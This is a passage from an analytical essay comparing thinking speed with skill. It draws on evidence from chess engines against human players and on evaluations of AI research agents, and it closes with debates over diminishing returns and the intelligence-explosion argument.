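If two players' lines cross, they must differ in how they use their time, because a difference in speed alone can't cause that. A human slowed to a tenth of normal speed is always 3.32 doublings behind the same human at full speed. If each doubling is worth 100 points, the gap is 332 points at every time control. If the gain per doubling shrinks as thinking time grows, the gap narrows, but the slowed player never gets ahead.

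### Erdil and Gwern on the computers of 1997

The AI researcher Ege Erdil and the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued about such a case in the comments on Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. One commenter had written that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done so far faster than humans. Gwern couldn't think of a system that was superhuman but slower than a human.

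Erdil gave the home computers of 1997 as an example of AI that was superhuman but slow. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match that year. It was a supercomputer with hundreds of special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, according to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Engines on ordinary hardware were rated only 2400 to 2500 Elo, but Erdil held that they would obviously have been stronger than Deep Blue if they had run for long enough. Erdil added that people say AI can do a task only once it beats the best humans at normal speed, which makes it almost true by definition that AI is faster.

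Gwern replied that extra time had historically favoured the human. Humans examine far fewer lines than a machine but choose them much better, so they can follow the important ones deeper. On this view, engines had a chance only in fast games, and the human's advantage would grow with days for each move. Gwern also doubted that a home computer with perhaps 16 megabytes of memory could make use of so much time.

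As another commenter pointed out, Erdil and Gwern were discussing different handicaps. Erdil gave extra time only to the machine, while Gwern gave it to both players. Both can be right, as in the invented example, where the machine loses when both sides have five days but matches its opponent when it has 22 times as long.

Gwern accepted that a machine with unlimited time would win, but thought this was close to trivial. By that standard, computers became superhuman at chess as soon as someone wrote down a search procedure that would eventually finish. The important measure is therefore how much extra time the machine needs. A program that needs a few hundred times as long as Kasparov is a slow chess player, but one that needs longer than the age of the universe can't usefully be said to play chess.

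### Shannon's two strategies

Gwern's argument draws on a distinction from Claude Shannon. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes two ways for a machine to search. A type A program examines every legal move and every reply down to a fixed depth. A type B program follows forcing lines further and selects which others to explore, so that it "does not waste its time in totally pointless variations" (quoted in Chess Programming Wiki, *Type B Strategy*).

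With 30 legal moves in each position, an exhaustive search six half-moves deep reaches 30^6, or 729 million, positions. A player who considers only three moves in each position could look 18 half-moves ahead with the same effort. Doubling the effort deepens the exhaustive search by 0.2 half-moves and the selective one by 0.63. If the selective player chooses well, it should gain more Elo per doubling.

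But a search that examines only three moves may leave out the right one, and searching those three more deeply won't find it. An exhaustive search never has this problem within its depth, and with unlimited time it would reach the end of every game and play perfectly. Gwern's further claim, that a player who falls behind at long time controls stays behind for good, may therefore hold for any amount of time a real player could have, but not for unlimited time, because no player can stay ahead of perfect play.

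According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, the selective strategy was more popular among early programmers until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made exhaustive programs stronger. Selective programs sometimes missed serious tactics because their rules had discarded the key move. Today's engines combine the two approaches. Stockfish is both fast and extremely selective, so Gwern's argument applies much better to 1990s engines than to current ones.

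### More time for the machine alone

At the end of 1997, the best home-computer program on the Swedish rating list was rated 2418, and Kasparov was rated about 2800. Under the old rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling, the program would have needed between 50 and 250 times as long to close the gap of roughly 400 points. If Kasparov took three minutes a move, the computer would have needed between two and a half and 13 hours. At the 36 points per doubling implied by hippke's experiment with Rebel 6.0, it would have needed about 2,200 times as long, or about four and a half days a move.

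That experiment comes closest to testing Erdil's claim. With nearly 200 times its original computation, Rebel was still an estimated 100 Elo points below Kasparov. The estimate could be off by 100 points either way, so Rebel may have been level with Kasparov or about 200 points below him.

Gwern's point about memory probably makes the factor larger without ruling out Erdil's claim. A conventional engine follows one line at a time, so the search itself needs very little memory, and the engine uses the rest for a table of analysed positions. Once the table is full, the engine overwrites old entries and has to repeat some work. At 16 bytes per entry, 16 megabytes hold a million positions, and a program that examines 100,000 positions a second could fill the table in ten seconds. Home computers would therefore have had full tables for most of a three-minute move, and they still played better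 with more time.

According to hippke, the size of the table changes Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo at ordinary speeds, but a small table would lose more Elo at days per move. Rebel also had 128 megabytes in its match against Stockfish, more than a typical home computer of Rebel's time, so its result doesn't include the full effect of a small memory.

Erdil seems to be right that the home computers of 1997 could have reached Kasparov's level if given hundreds or a few thousand times as long to think, but nobody has shown that they would "obviously" have passed Deep Blue.

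Erdil also suggested that the extra time a machine needs falls quickly, so machines go from much slower than the best humans to much faster in a short period. This fits what happened in chess. Programs on commercially available computers drew matches with leading grandmasters in 2002 and 2003 and won decisively in 2005 and 2006, with no extra time. Faster processors and better programs removed a handicap of a hundredfold or more in under ten years.

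### More time for both players

In July 1998, a later version of Rebel played Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, at three speeds. Rebel ran on a PC with an AMD processor, and both sides had the same amount of time. The newspaper reports collected in Rebel's *Press releases* give the results of the faster games, and Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998) gives the results of the slow games.

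| Type of game | Games | Rebel | Anand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, 5 minutes a side | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 minutes a side | 2 | 1½ | ½ |
| Classical | 2 | ½ | 1½ |

This is what Gwern's argument predicts. Rebel scored 75% in the six faster games and 25% in the two slow ones. Two games are not much evidence, but if Rebel had been strong enough to score 75% at every speed, with a 30% chance of a draw in each game, Anand would have had only a 7% chance of scoring at least 1½ points in the two slow ones.

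Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, did even worse with days per move. It examined about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*. That November it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). In the same month it began a correspondence match against Michael Valvo, who held the lower title of International Master. Valvo won 2–0, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Michael Valvo*.

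Valvo was in effect playing unaided, because the best home computer on the Swedish list was then rated below 2000 and would have been little help to a master. *Deep Thought (Computer)*, a list of the machine's games, gives the time limit as one move every three days, but Deep Thought may not have computed for that long on each move. If it stopped after a few minutes, the match was closer to time odds in Valvo's favour.

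Besides having more time to think, correspondence players can move the pieces around on a board, write down their analysis and look up similar positions in books. Some of Valvo's advantage may have come from these aids. The strongest humans could also beat Deep Thought without taking days to think, as Kasparov did in both games of a fast match in October 1989.

### When correspondence players fell behind

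Correspondence masters were still winning plenty of games in the mid-1990s. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls winning the North American Invitational in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when publicly available engines were too weak to influence play much. Edwards, who later became world correspondence champion, has since checked those games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them, so days of human thought evidently left much room for improvement.

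By 2003, engines had become strong opponents at this pace too. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel played one game against each of six engines, whose identities were hidden behind planet names. In *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence Chess Lives"), he reported that the engines led 3½–1½ with one game unfinished, and that they had shown unexpected potential at long thinking times.

Nickel also blamed his own play. He had set himself a target of 4½ points, took unsound risks to avoid draws, and was playing about 25 other correspondence games alongside a full-time job. Human operators were meant to get the best play out of the engines, and one operator's role in a decisive game led to a dispute. Three of the operators were meanwhile scoring about 50% in 30 games against correspondence players of mixed strength, though Nickel didn't know which programs they were using.

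Nickel did much better against Hydra, a chess supercomputer that examined about 40 million positions a second. He won their first two correspondence games and the match by 2½–½ (player profile, *Arno Nickel*). He argued in an interview that extra time had not helped Hydra in quiet positions: "Once the machine has got the wrong idea, it will not correct itself" (Lutzenberger, *Adams can beat Hydra!*). He therefore thought that Michael Adams, the world number seven, might draw a six-game match against a version five times as fast. Hydra won that match 5½–½ (ChessBase, *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005).

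Hydra crushed Adams, an elite grandmaster, over several hours and lost to Nickel, a correspondence player, over several months, but Nickel was free to use engines and Adams was not. Nickel wrote that neither a human nor a machine could solve the problems in one of the Hydra games alone. The correspondence match is therefore evidence that a human with an engine could beat a much faster engine at that pace. Hydra's result against Adams also helps Erdil's case, because it shows that a machine can beat one of the best unaided humans without correcting its misjudgements in quiet positions.

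A tournament in which players could consult engines suggests that more time can also change who is stronger in faster games. Each side had one hour plus 15 seconds a move, and neither Hydra nor the other leading programs got far playing without human advice. Nickel thought the programs would probably have done better in games of 15 minutes or less, where humans have little time to add anything.

Engines probably overtook unaided humans at correspondence pace between 1996, when Edwards found them of little use, and 2005, when Nickel was losing to them despite having access to computers. The date is uncertain because strong players began using engines before anyone had established which was stronger. That would be after Deep Blue's victory, as Gwern guessed, and several years after home computers overtook top players at blitz.

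### Correspondence chess with engines on both sides

Humans working with engines kept an advantage for longer. Edwards describes two games he won by finding opening moves that the engines of the time had misjudged. In one, the engines preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, while the move Edwards found led to a winning one. In the other, from 2017, a shallow search showed the new move losing a piece, and its strength became clear only several moves later. Edwards had prepared both ideas before the games began.

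Edwards thinks neural-network engines have removed most of these chances. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game, his plan required more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

In the next final, which ran from 2022 to 2025, nobody won a game by outplaying an opponent. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) reports 126 draws and 10 wins, all of which followed the death of one of the players, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. Ten players shared the title. The following final started with 15 players instead of 17 because too few qualified players agreed to take part.

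So many top games are drawn that their results can no longer show whether a human adds anything to an engine at days per move. Gwern mentioned a belief among computer chess enthusiasts that correspondence experts using engines would still beat engines alone, but said nobody had tested it. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on Lichess, one member called human help pretty much useless now. Another had earlier pointed out that the qualifying rounds of the world championship still produce decisive games, and attributed them to weaker humans using the same engines. If that explanation is right, weaker players still lose correspondence games through their own decisions, even if good decisions are no longer enough to beat the strongest opponents.

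## Extra time outside chess: AI agents and human experts on research tasks

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave AI agents and human experts the machine-learning research problems in its benchmark RE-Bench. The agents did better with a two-hour budget, but the experts did better with a much longer one. The humans therefore gained more from extra time, as grandmasters once did against computers in chess.

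However, the two sides used the extra time differently. A human expert keeps working on one solution and can use in the sixth hour what they learned in the third. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* says the testers extended the agents' budget by running several independent trials and keeping the best result. This helped the agents considerably but didn't bring them to the level of the top experts.

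Independent attempts give diminishing returns because the agent carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. If an agent's scores are normally distributed across attempts, the best of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. The first doubling adds 0.56 standard deviations and the fourth adds 0.34. Some of the experts' advantage on long budgets may therefore have come from dividing the agents' time into independent attempts.

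A chess engine uses extra time only to search more. A research agent can be given more reasoning before each step, more attempts, more experiments, or more days for all three. The studies below differ in which of these they vary.

Later models still often fell short on the RE-Bench tasks. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) analysed 24,008 runs by 21 models on METR's tasks. It reports that runs on RE-Bench tasks ended below the task's reference score 73.4% of the time, compared with 47.0% for a set of moderately difficult tasks and 0.7% for short, well-defined ones. Across the whole archive, the average run that fell short used 8.6 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) as the average run that succeeded. That doesn't mean working longer made the results worse, because hard tasks take longer and also fail more often, just as chess players blunder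 more on the moves they think about longest.

### Where the comparison stands in 2026

The 2024 result no longer holds for current agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR report, November 2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

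METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to each model's chance of success. A model's time horizon is the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a chess time control, it does not limit how long the model can think. A model may finish a task that takes a human 27 hours in far less time, or may use a great deal of computation on it. When horizons double, models succeed half the time on tasks that take humans twice as long, but they have not necessarily been given more time.

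Multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed as human time rose from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

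The philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their time horizons, part of their apparent progress comes from spending more on computation. A chess engine's rating would rise for the same reason if its testers doubled its thinking time every year without reporting it.

Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. These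 results don't compare shorter and longer budgets, so they don't show whether more time would have closed the gap.

METR has also begun to compare humans and agents by money spent, which puts wages, chips and tokens on one scale. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the human and AI performance curves cross. It was first applied to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the early results for agents underwhelming, but noted that the newest models could change them.

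In a companion note, METR (2026) considers measuring how much each agent must spend to reach a fixed target score. This is close to finding equivalent time odds, with dollars in place of minutes. If each new model cut the cost of every score by the same factor, that factor would describe the whole improvement. METR gives some reason to doubt this, because new models seem to help most at high spending. Stockfish's developers found a similar pattern in chess, where the time-odds factor between versions 14 and 17 rose from about 6 to about 16 in longer games. The measure also has no finite value for an agent that can't reach the target at any price.

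METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes still closer to the chess measurement. It randomly assigned people to work with one of two AI models from Anthropic, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same training script. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so having the better model was equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much time. However, the experiment measured the humans' working time, and it was a pilot with a single task.

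For a whole laboratory, time and skill are much harder to separate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research, which involves both better models and more hours of work.

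### Agents with days instead of hours

The company Prime Intellect let 18 models work on a version of the NanoGPT contest, several of them for three days or more. The extra time here was calendar time, and the number of experiments and the amount of reasoning grew with it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best score after 24 hours and at the end, and how much of the gap to the human record the final score closed. The 24-hour percentages in the table are calculated from those figures.

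| Model | Gap closed after 1 day | Gap closed at the end | Length of run | Average gain per doubling after day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | 13 points |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 12 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days | 15 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 days | 3 points |

Opus 4.8 was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol Pro after one day but ahead by the end, although its run was slightly shorter. The curves of two AI agents can therefore cross, as can those of a human and a machine.

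The scores, where lower is better, also allow a rough estimate of time odds. Fable 5 reached 3,010 in one day, and Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 in a three-day run. Opus 5 reached 3,045 in one day, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042 in a run of about six days. To reach similar scores, Opus 4.8 therefore needed up to three times as long as Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed up to about six times as long as Opus 5. The weaker models may have needed less time, since their best scores could have come before their runs ended.

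These comparisons are much looser than the Stockfish matches. The table shows the best results from 153 runs, the agents worked through different software, and the runs that lasted longest may have been the ones that were going well. With only two points per model, we also can't tell whether the gain per doubling was shrinking. The results do show that some agents keep improving for days, which readers might have doubted after the RE-Bench result. Newer models have probably changed the figures again. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a budget version of the same contest.

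### Skill measured in experiments saved

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of research, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The human or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

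The test has eight tasks. Their details are secret, but a sample task left out of the test involves selecting the best 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human baseline. They then tested 20 models, with six runs per task.

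The best model, Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert reaches a certain score after the full 40 hours of chip time and a model first reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. A multiplier of 2.3 would mean reaching that score after about 17 hours. This example is simplified, because the published figure is an average over runs and tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the experts partly through an older model.

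Like equivalent time odds, the multiplier compares two sides at the point where they do equally well. It doesn't require deciding how much better a score of 1.5 is than a score of 1, and draws can't compress the result.

The time saved here, though, is chip time. The budget doesn't count the researcher's own thinking, which is limited only by the 120 hours on the clock. A model that thought ten times as fast but proposed the same experiments would get the same multiplier. Opus 5.5 scores well because it needs fewer or shorter experiments to reach the same result, so the multiplier measures skill, expressed as the extra experimental time a less skilled researcher would need to match it.

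The comparison also measures only when the stronger side reaches the weaker side's final score. Experts with 92 hours of chip time, 2.3 times their actual budget, might still not match what Opus 5.5 achieved in 40. The time odds between the two Stockfish versions depended on which one's speed changed, and the same could be true in research. Each chess match also has its own time control, whereas the earlier score in *TasteVal* comes from partway through a run planned for 40 hours. A participant who knew they had only 17 hours might have worked differently.

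The human baseline takes the best expert attempt on each task, while the models' figures average all their runs, so a typical expert would be further behind. But because the multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

That trend depends heavily on how progress is measured. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The models' final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the time taken, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

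Both can be true if extra experiments bring only small improvements. Suppose each doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert finishes at 1. A model that finishes at 1.1 is one doubling ahead and has a multiplier of 2. A model that finishes at 1.3 is three doublings ahead and has a multiplier of 8. Its score is 18% better than the first model's, but its multiplier is four times as large. Similarly, in the formula for time odds in chess, 2^(D/g), a small change in D produces a large change in the odds when g is small.

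Better models also seem to benefit more from the last hours. After the 30th hour of chip time, 21% of runs with the older GPT-5 improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% of runs with Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. This resembles the finding that Stockfish 17 gains more from a doubling of thinking time than Stockfish 14, although the percentages don't measure the size of the improvements.

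The tasks are less open-ended than most research, since every solution gets a clear score and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and all scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts never had to work without scores. But both falls are consistent with METR's finding that models are weaker where success is hard to check.

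The test also provides little evidence about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, and 72% of them combined existing methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent something new, or these problems may not require it.

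### More reasoning before each answer

*TasteVal* also comes close to measuring a gain per doubling of thought. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 on six of the tasks at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep generating text between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The chip budget stayed at 40 hours, so they were increasing the model's thinking rather than the number of experiments.

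The compute multiplier rose with the amount of reasoning across all four settings. From maximum effort to the fourth setting, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 (0.46 doublings) and the total cost rose by 53% (0.61 doublings). The return on reasoning alone is probably lower, because the total cost includes the chip and the coding agent. The 95% interval for the factor of 1.38 is 0.86 to 2.18, so the last step may have gained nothing. In the transcripts, the model used the extra time to read more widely, predict results in advance and decide what would make it stop an experiment.

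With the extra reasoning, Opus 5.0 became statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5, at a total cost 42% higher. The older model had roughly made up for its weaker judgement by thinking more, though the intervals are so wide that there could still be a sizeable gap between the two.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research ideas without running experiments. It gave them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 48% of the pairs at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. Guessing would give about 50%, and human experts are estimated to score 77%. The extra reasoning therefore took the model from chance level to less than halfway between chance and the experts. Each percentage has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the true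 improvement could be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

Outside chess, the gains from extra time are less consistent. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of two coding agents and found apparent gains on only some measures. One agent spent a median of $0.60 per run and the other $4.19, with comparable results. In *FML-bench* (2026), six research agents made 162 runs on nine tasks. The correlation between tokens used and results was 0.09, which could be chance, and the correlation between elapsed time and results was 0.17. These correlations are weak evidence about extra time, because nobody assigned the agents different budgets and an agent that is stuck may well use more tokens and time.

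The type of task can matter more than the amount of reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

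A plausible explanation is the one Alsakka gave for chess networks, which make systematic errors that a longer search does not correct. Similarly, a model that misreads a picture at the start may still count the wrong mugs, however long it reasons about the steam.

The errors can't all be systematic, though, because the same five models reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Extra attempts helped, even though extra reasoning did little. In practice, only someone who can tell which answer is right can use that gain. A research agent whose experiments return a score can keep its best attempt, but a model judging a proposal or looking at a photograph has no such check.

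## The argument from chess to faster minds

The chess measurements seem to show that speed is a poor substitute for skill. Carrying that over to artificial minds takes an argument roughly like this:

1. Doubling a chess player's thinking time adds only a limited amount of strength.
2. Each further doubling adds less than the one before.
3. Other intellectual work resembles chess in both respects.
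4. A faster mind would use its speed only to think longer about each decision.
5. Therefore, a human-level mind running much faster would fall well short of a much more skilled one.

The assumption that speed buys only longer thought is easy to leave unstated, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

### Felten and Thorstad on diminishing returns

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and the philosopher David Thorstad have both used diminishing returns to argue against a prediction I. J. Good made in the 1960s, though neither was comparing a fast mind with a skilled one. Good expected that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

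Felten made the case in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. Machine design might follow the same pattern. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, squaring its intelligence only doubles that rate, and over a time T its intelligence grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten granted that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but found it very plausible.

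Felten's graph supports the claim that the gain per doubling is limited, but not that it shrinks. By his figures, ratings rose about 50 Elo a year while computing power doubled every 18 months. That is a steady 75 Elo per doubling, part of which came from better software. The evidence that the gain shrinks comes from tests of a single program, such as fastgm's, in which Komodo 9.3's gain per doubling fell from 144 Elo to 51 with successive doublings.

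Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, extends the argument beyond chess. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become that many times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He invites anyone who objects that measures such as Elo track intelligence badly to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has produced a plausible one.

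### Elo and the odds of winning

Several of Felten's readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential rise in something else. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* sets out the mathematics. Give each player a strength γ, so that player A's expected score against player B is

γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

One can think of γ as a number of lottery tickets, with a random draw deciding the game. A player's Elo rating is 400 × log10(γ), plus a constant. If each doubling of thinking time adds g Elo points, γ grows as a power of the time:

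γ ∝ time^(g/120)

The 120 is 400 × log10(2), the number of points that doubles a player's odds.

| Gain per doubling | Effect of one doubling on the odds | Effect of a 1,000-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Elo | 1.33 times | 18 times |
| 100 Elo | 1.78 times | 310 times |
| 120 Elo | 2 times | 1,000 times |

The result of Felten's model depends heavily on the choice of scale. If a machine's rate of improvement depended on its intelligence as winning odds depend on thinking time, then at 50 Elo per doubling its intelligence would grow roughly as T^1.7. At 120 Elo it would grow exponentially, and above 120 it would grow faster than exponentially.

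Replying in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the two scales give identical predictions and that anyone can convert a linear measure into an exponential one or the reverse. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo wide. That is a weak reason, since officials choose classes to organise tournaments, not to measure intelligence. A commenter went further, arguing that only the order of the players is real, so the growth rate of any such number proves nothing. Felten called this arguably correct for chess, but thought other tasks had a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

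Error rates have the same problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task with n steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The longest task that a system completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of completing a ten-step task rises only from 90% to 95%, but the longest task completed half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138. A software engineer who checks an AI's work after every short task will hardly notice the improvement, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible task will value it much more.

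This also gives Thorstad a candidate for the measure he asked for. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, and Fogelson and colleagues cite analyses in which they rise as a power of training computation. The measure is imperfect, because Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fogelson and colleagues also report sharply diminishing returns when a model gets more computation to think with, rather than more training. This finding matters more for the argument about speed, because a speed-up on a single task gives a model more computation to think with.

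We can compare speed with skill without relying on a particular scale. Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 at 60+0.6, whether we score the games in Elo or in odds. So the objection about scale weakens Felten's and Thorstad's claims about growth more than it weakens the argument that it takes a lot of speed to replace a little skill.

### The ceiling in chess

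Felten added that chess ratings would soon stop rising because nobody can play better than perfectly. A player who picks a wrong move 1% of the time in games of 50 moves averages one error every two games, so Felten supposed that half the games would be free of errors. Against a perfect opponent, the player would score 50% in those games and, at worst, lose the rest. The perfect opponent could then be rated at most 191 Elo higher, the same limit as when half the openings are certain draws.

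Felten cited research by Regan that put perfect play at about 3600, with Stockfish then at about 3400, and expected ratings to flatten within a few years. By 2021, as hippke noted, Stockfish 14 stood at 3745 on the CCRL blitz list. That list uses a different rating pool, so the number alone doesn't refute the forecast. Direct matches are better evidence. From balanced openings at 60+0.6, Stockfish 17 came out ahead of Stockfish 14 about a hundred times as often as it came out behind. Engines clearly still had much room to improve in 2018. Katja Grace wrote in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that she knew of "no particular upper bound" to chess performance. Felten's reasoning shows that performance against a perfect opponent must have an upper bound, but it is a poor guide to where that bound lies.

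It matters how much of the shrinking gain comes from the ceiling of perfect play, because other kinds of work may not have a ceiling. In Connect Four, a much simpler game, Neumann and Gros found that each doubling of the network's size added about the same Elo until the programs were within about 10 Elo of a perfect player. However, they varied the network's size, not its thinking time, and several of the chess curves for thinking time start to flatten well before perfect play.

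A single research question can have a ceiling too. Once a mathematician has a correct proof, more thought will not make it more correct. But the mathematician can always move on to another question, whereas a chess player in a dead drawn position can't choose a different goal. Researchers can also build tools, swap a hard problem for an easier one, or ask for help, all of which the rules of chess forbid.

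These differences suggest that extra time helps more in research than in chess, but missing information may make it help less. A chess player can see everything relevant on the board, so thought alone could in principle find the best move. In Fog of War chess, where much of the board is hidden, Obscuro gained only about 16 Elo from each of its last three doublings. A scientist who lacks a crucial measurement is in a similar position. Chess is therefore a reasonable model of a single hard judgement made with all the facts available, but a bad model of a year's work.

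### Grace's estimate from brain size

Human thinking might also gain more from extra hardware than a chess engine does. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, tried to put a number on this in 2015. Chess programs had taken about four decades to go from beginner level to beating Kasparov, which suggested that general AI might also cross the human range slowly. But human thought might scale better. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated that doubling the size of a brain is worth about 300 Elo, against 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. The estimate has four steps:

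1. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 7 standard deviations, since 1.1 multiplied by itself seven times is roughly 2.
2. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about one third, so 7 standard deviations of size go with roughly 2 of intelligence.
3. Two standard deviations of intelligence are 30 IQ points, for which the chess grandmaster Jonathan Levitt's rule gives 300 Elo.
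4. As a check, one standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 Elo. If intelligence accounts for half the variation in skill, 2 standard deviations of intelligence again give 300.

Grace called the calculation very rough and each correlation problematic, but the correlation between brain size and intelligence has held up fairly well. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reviews estimates from 0.24 to 0.39, including 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people. A correlation of a third is well within that range. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) gathered data on more than 26,000 people because earlier summaries had disagreed so much.

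The step from intelligence to chess skill is much weaker. *Chess and IQ* (billwall) gives Levitt's rule, which predicts that someone with many years of tournament play and study will have a rating of ten times their IQ plus 1,000. It also reports that a team of psychologists measured Kasparov's IQ at 135 in 1987–88. The rule would give him a rating of 2350, several hundred points below his actual strength.

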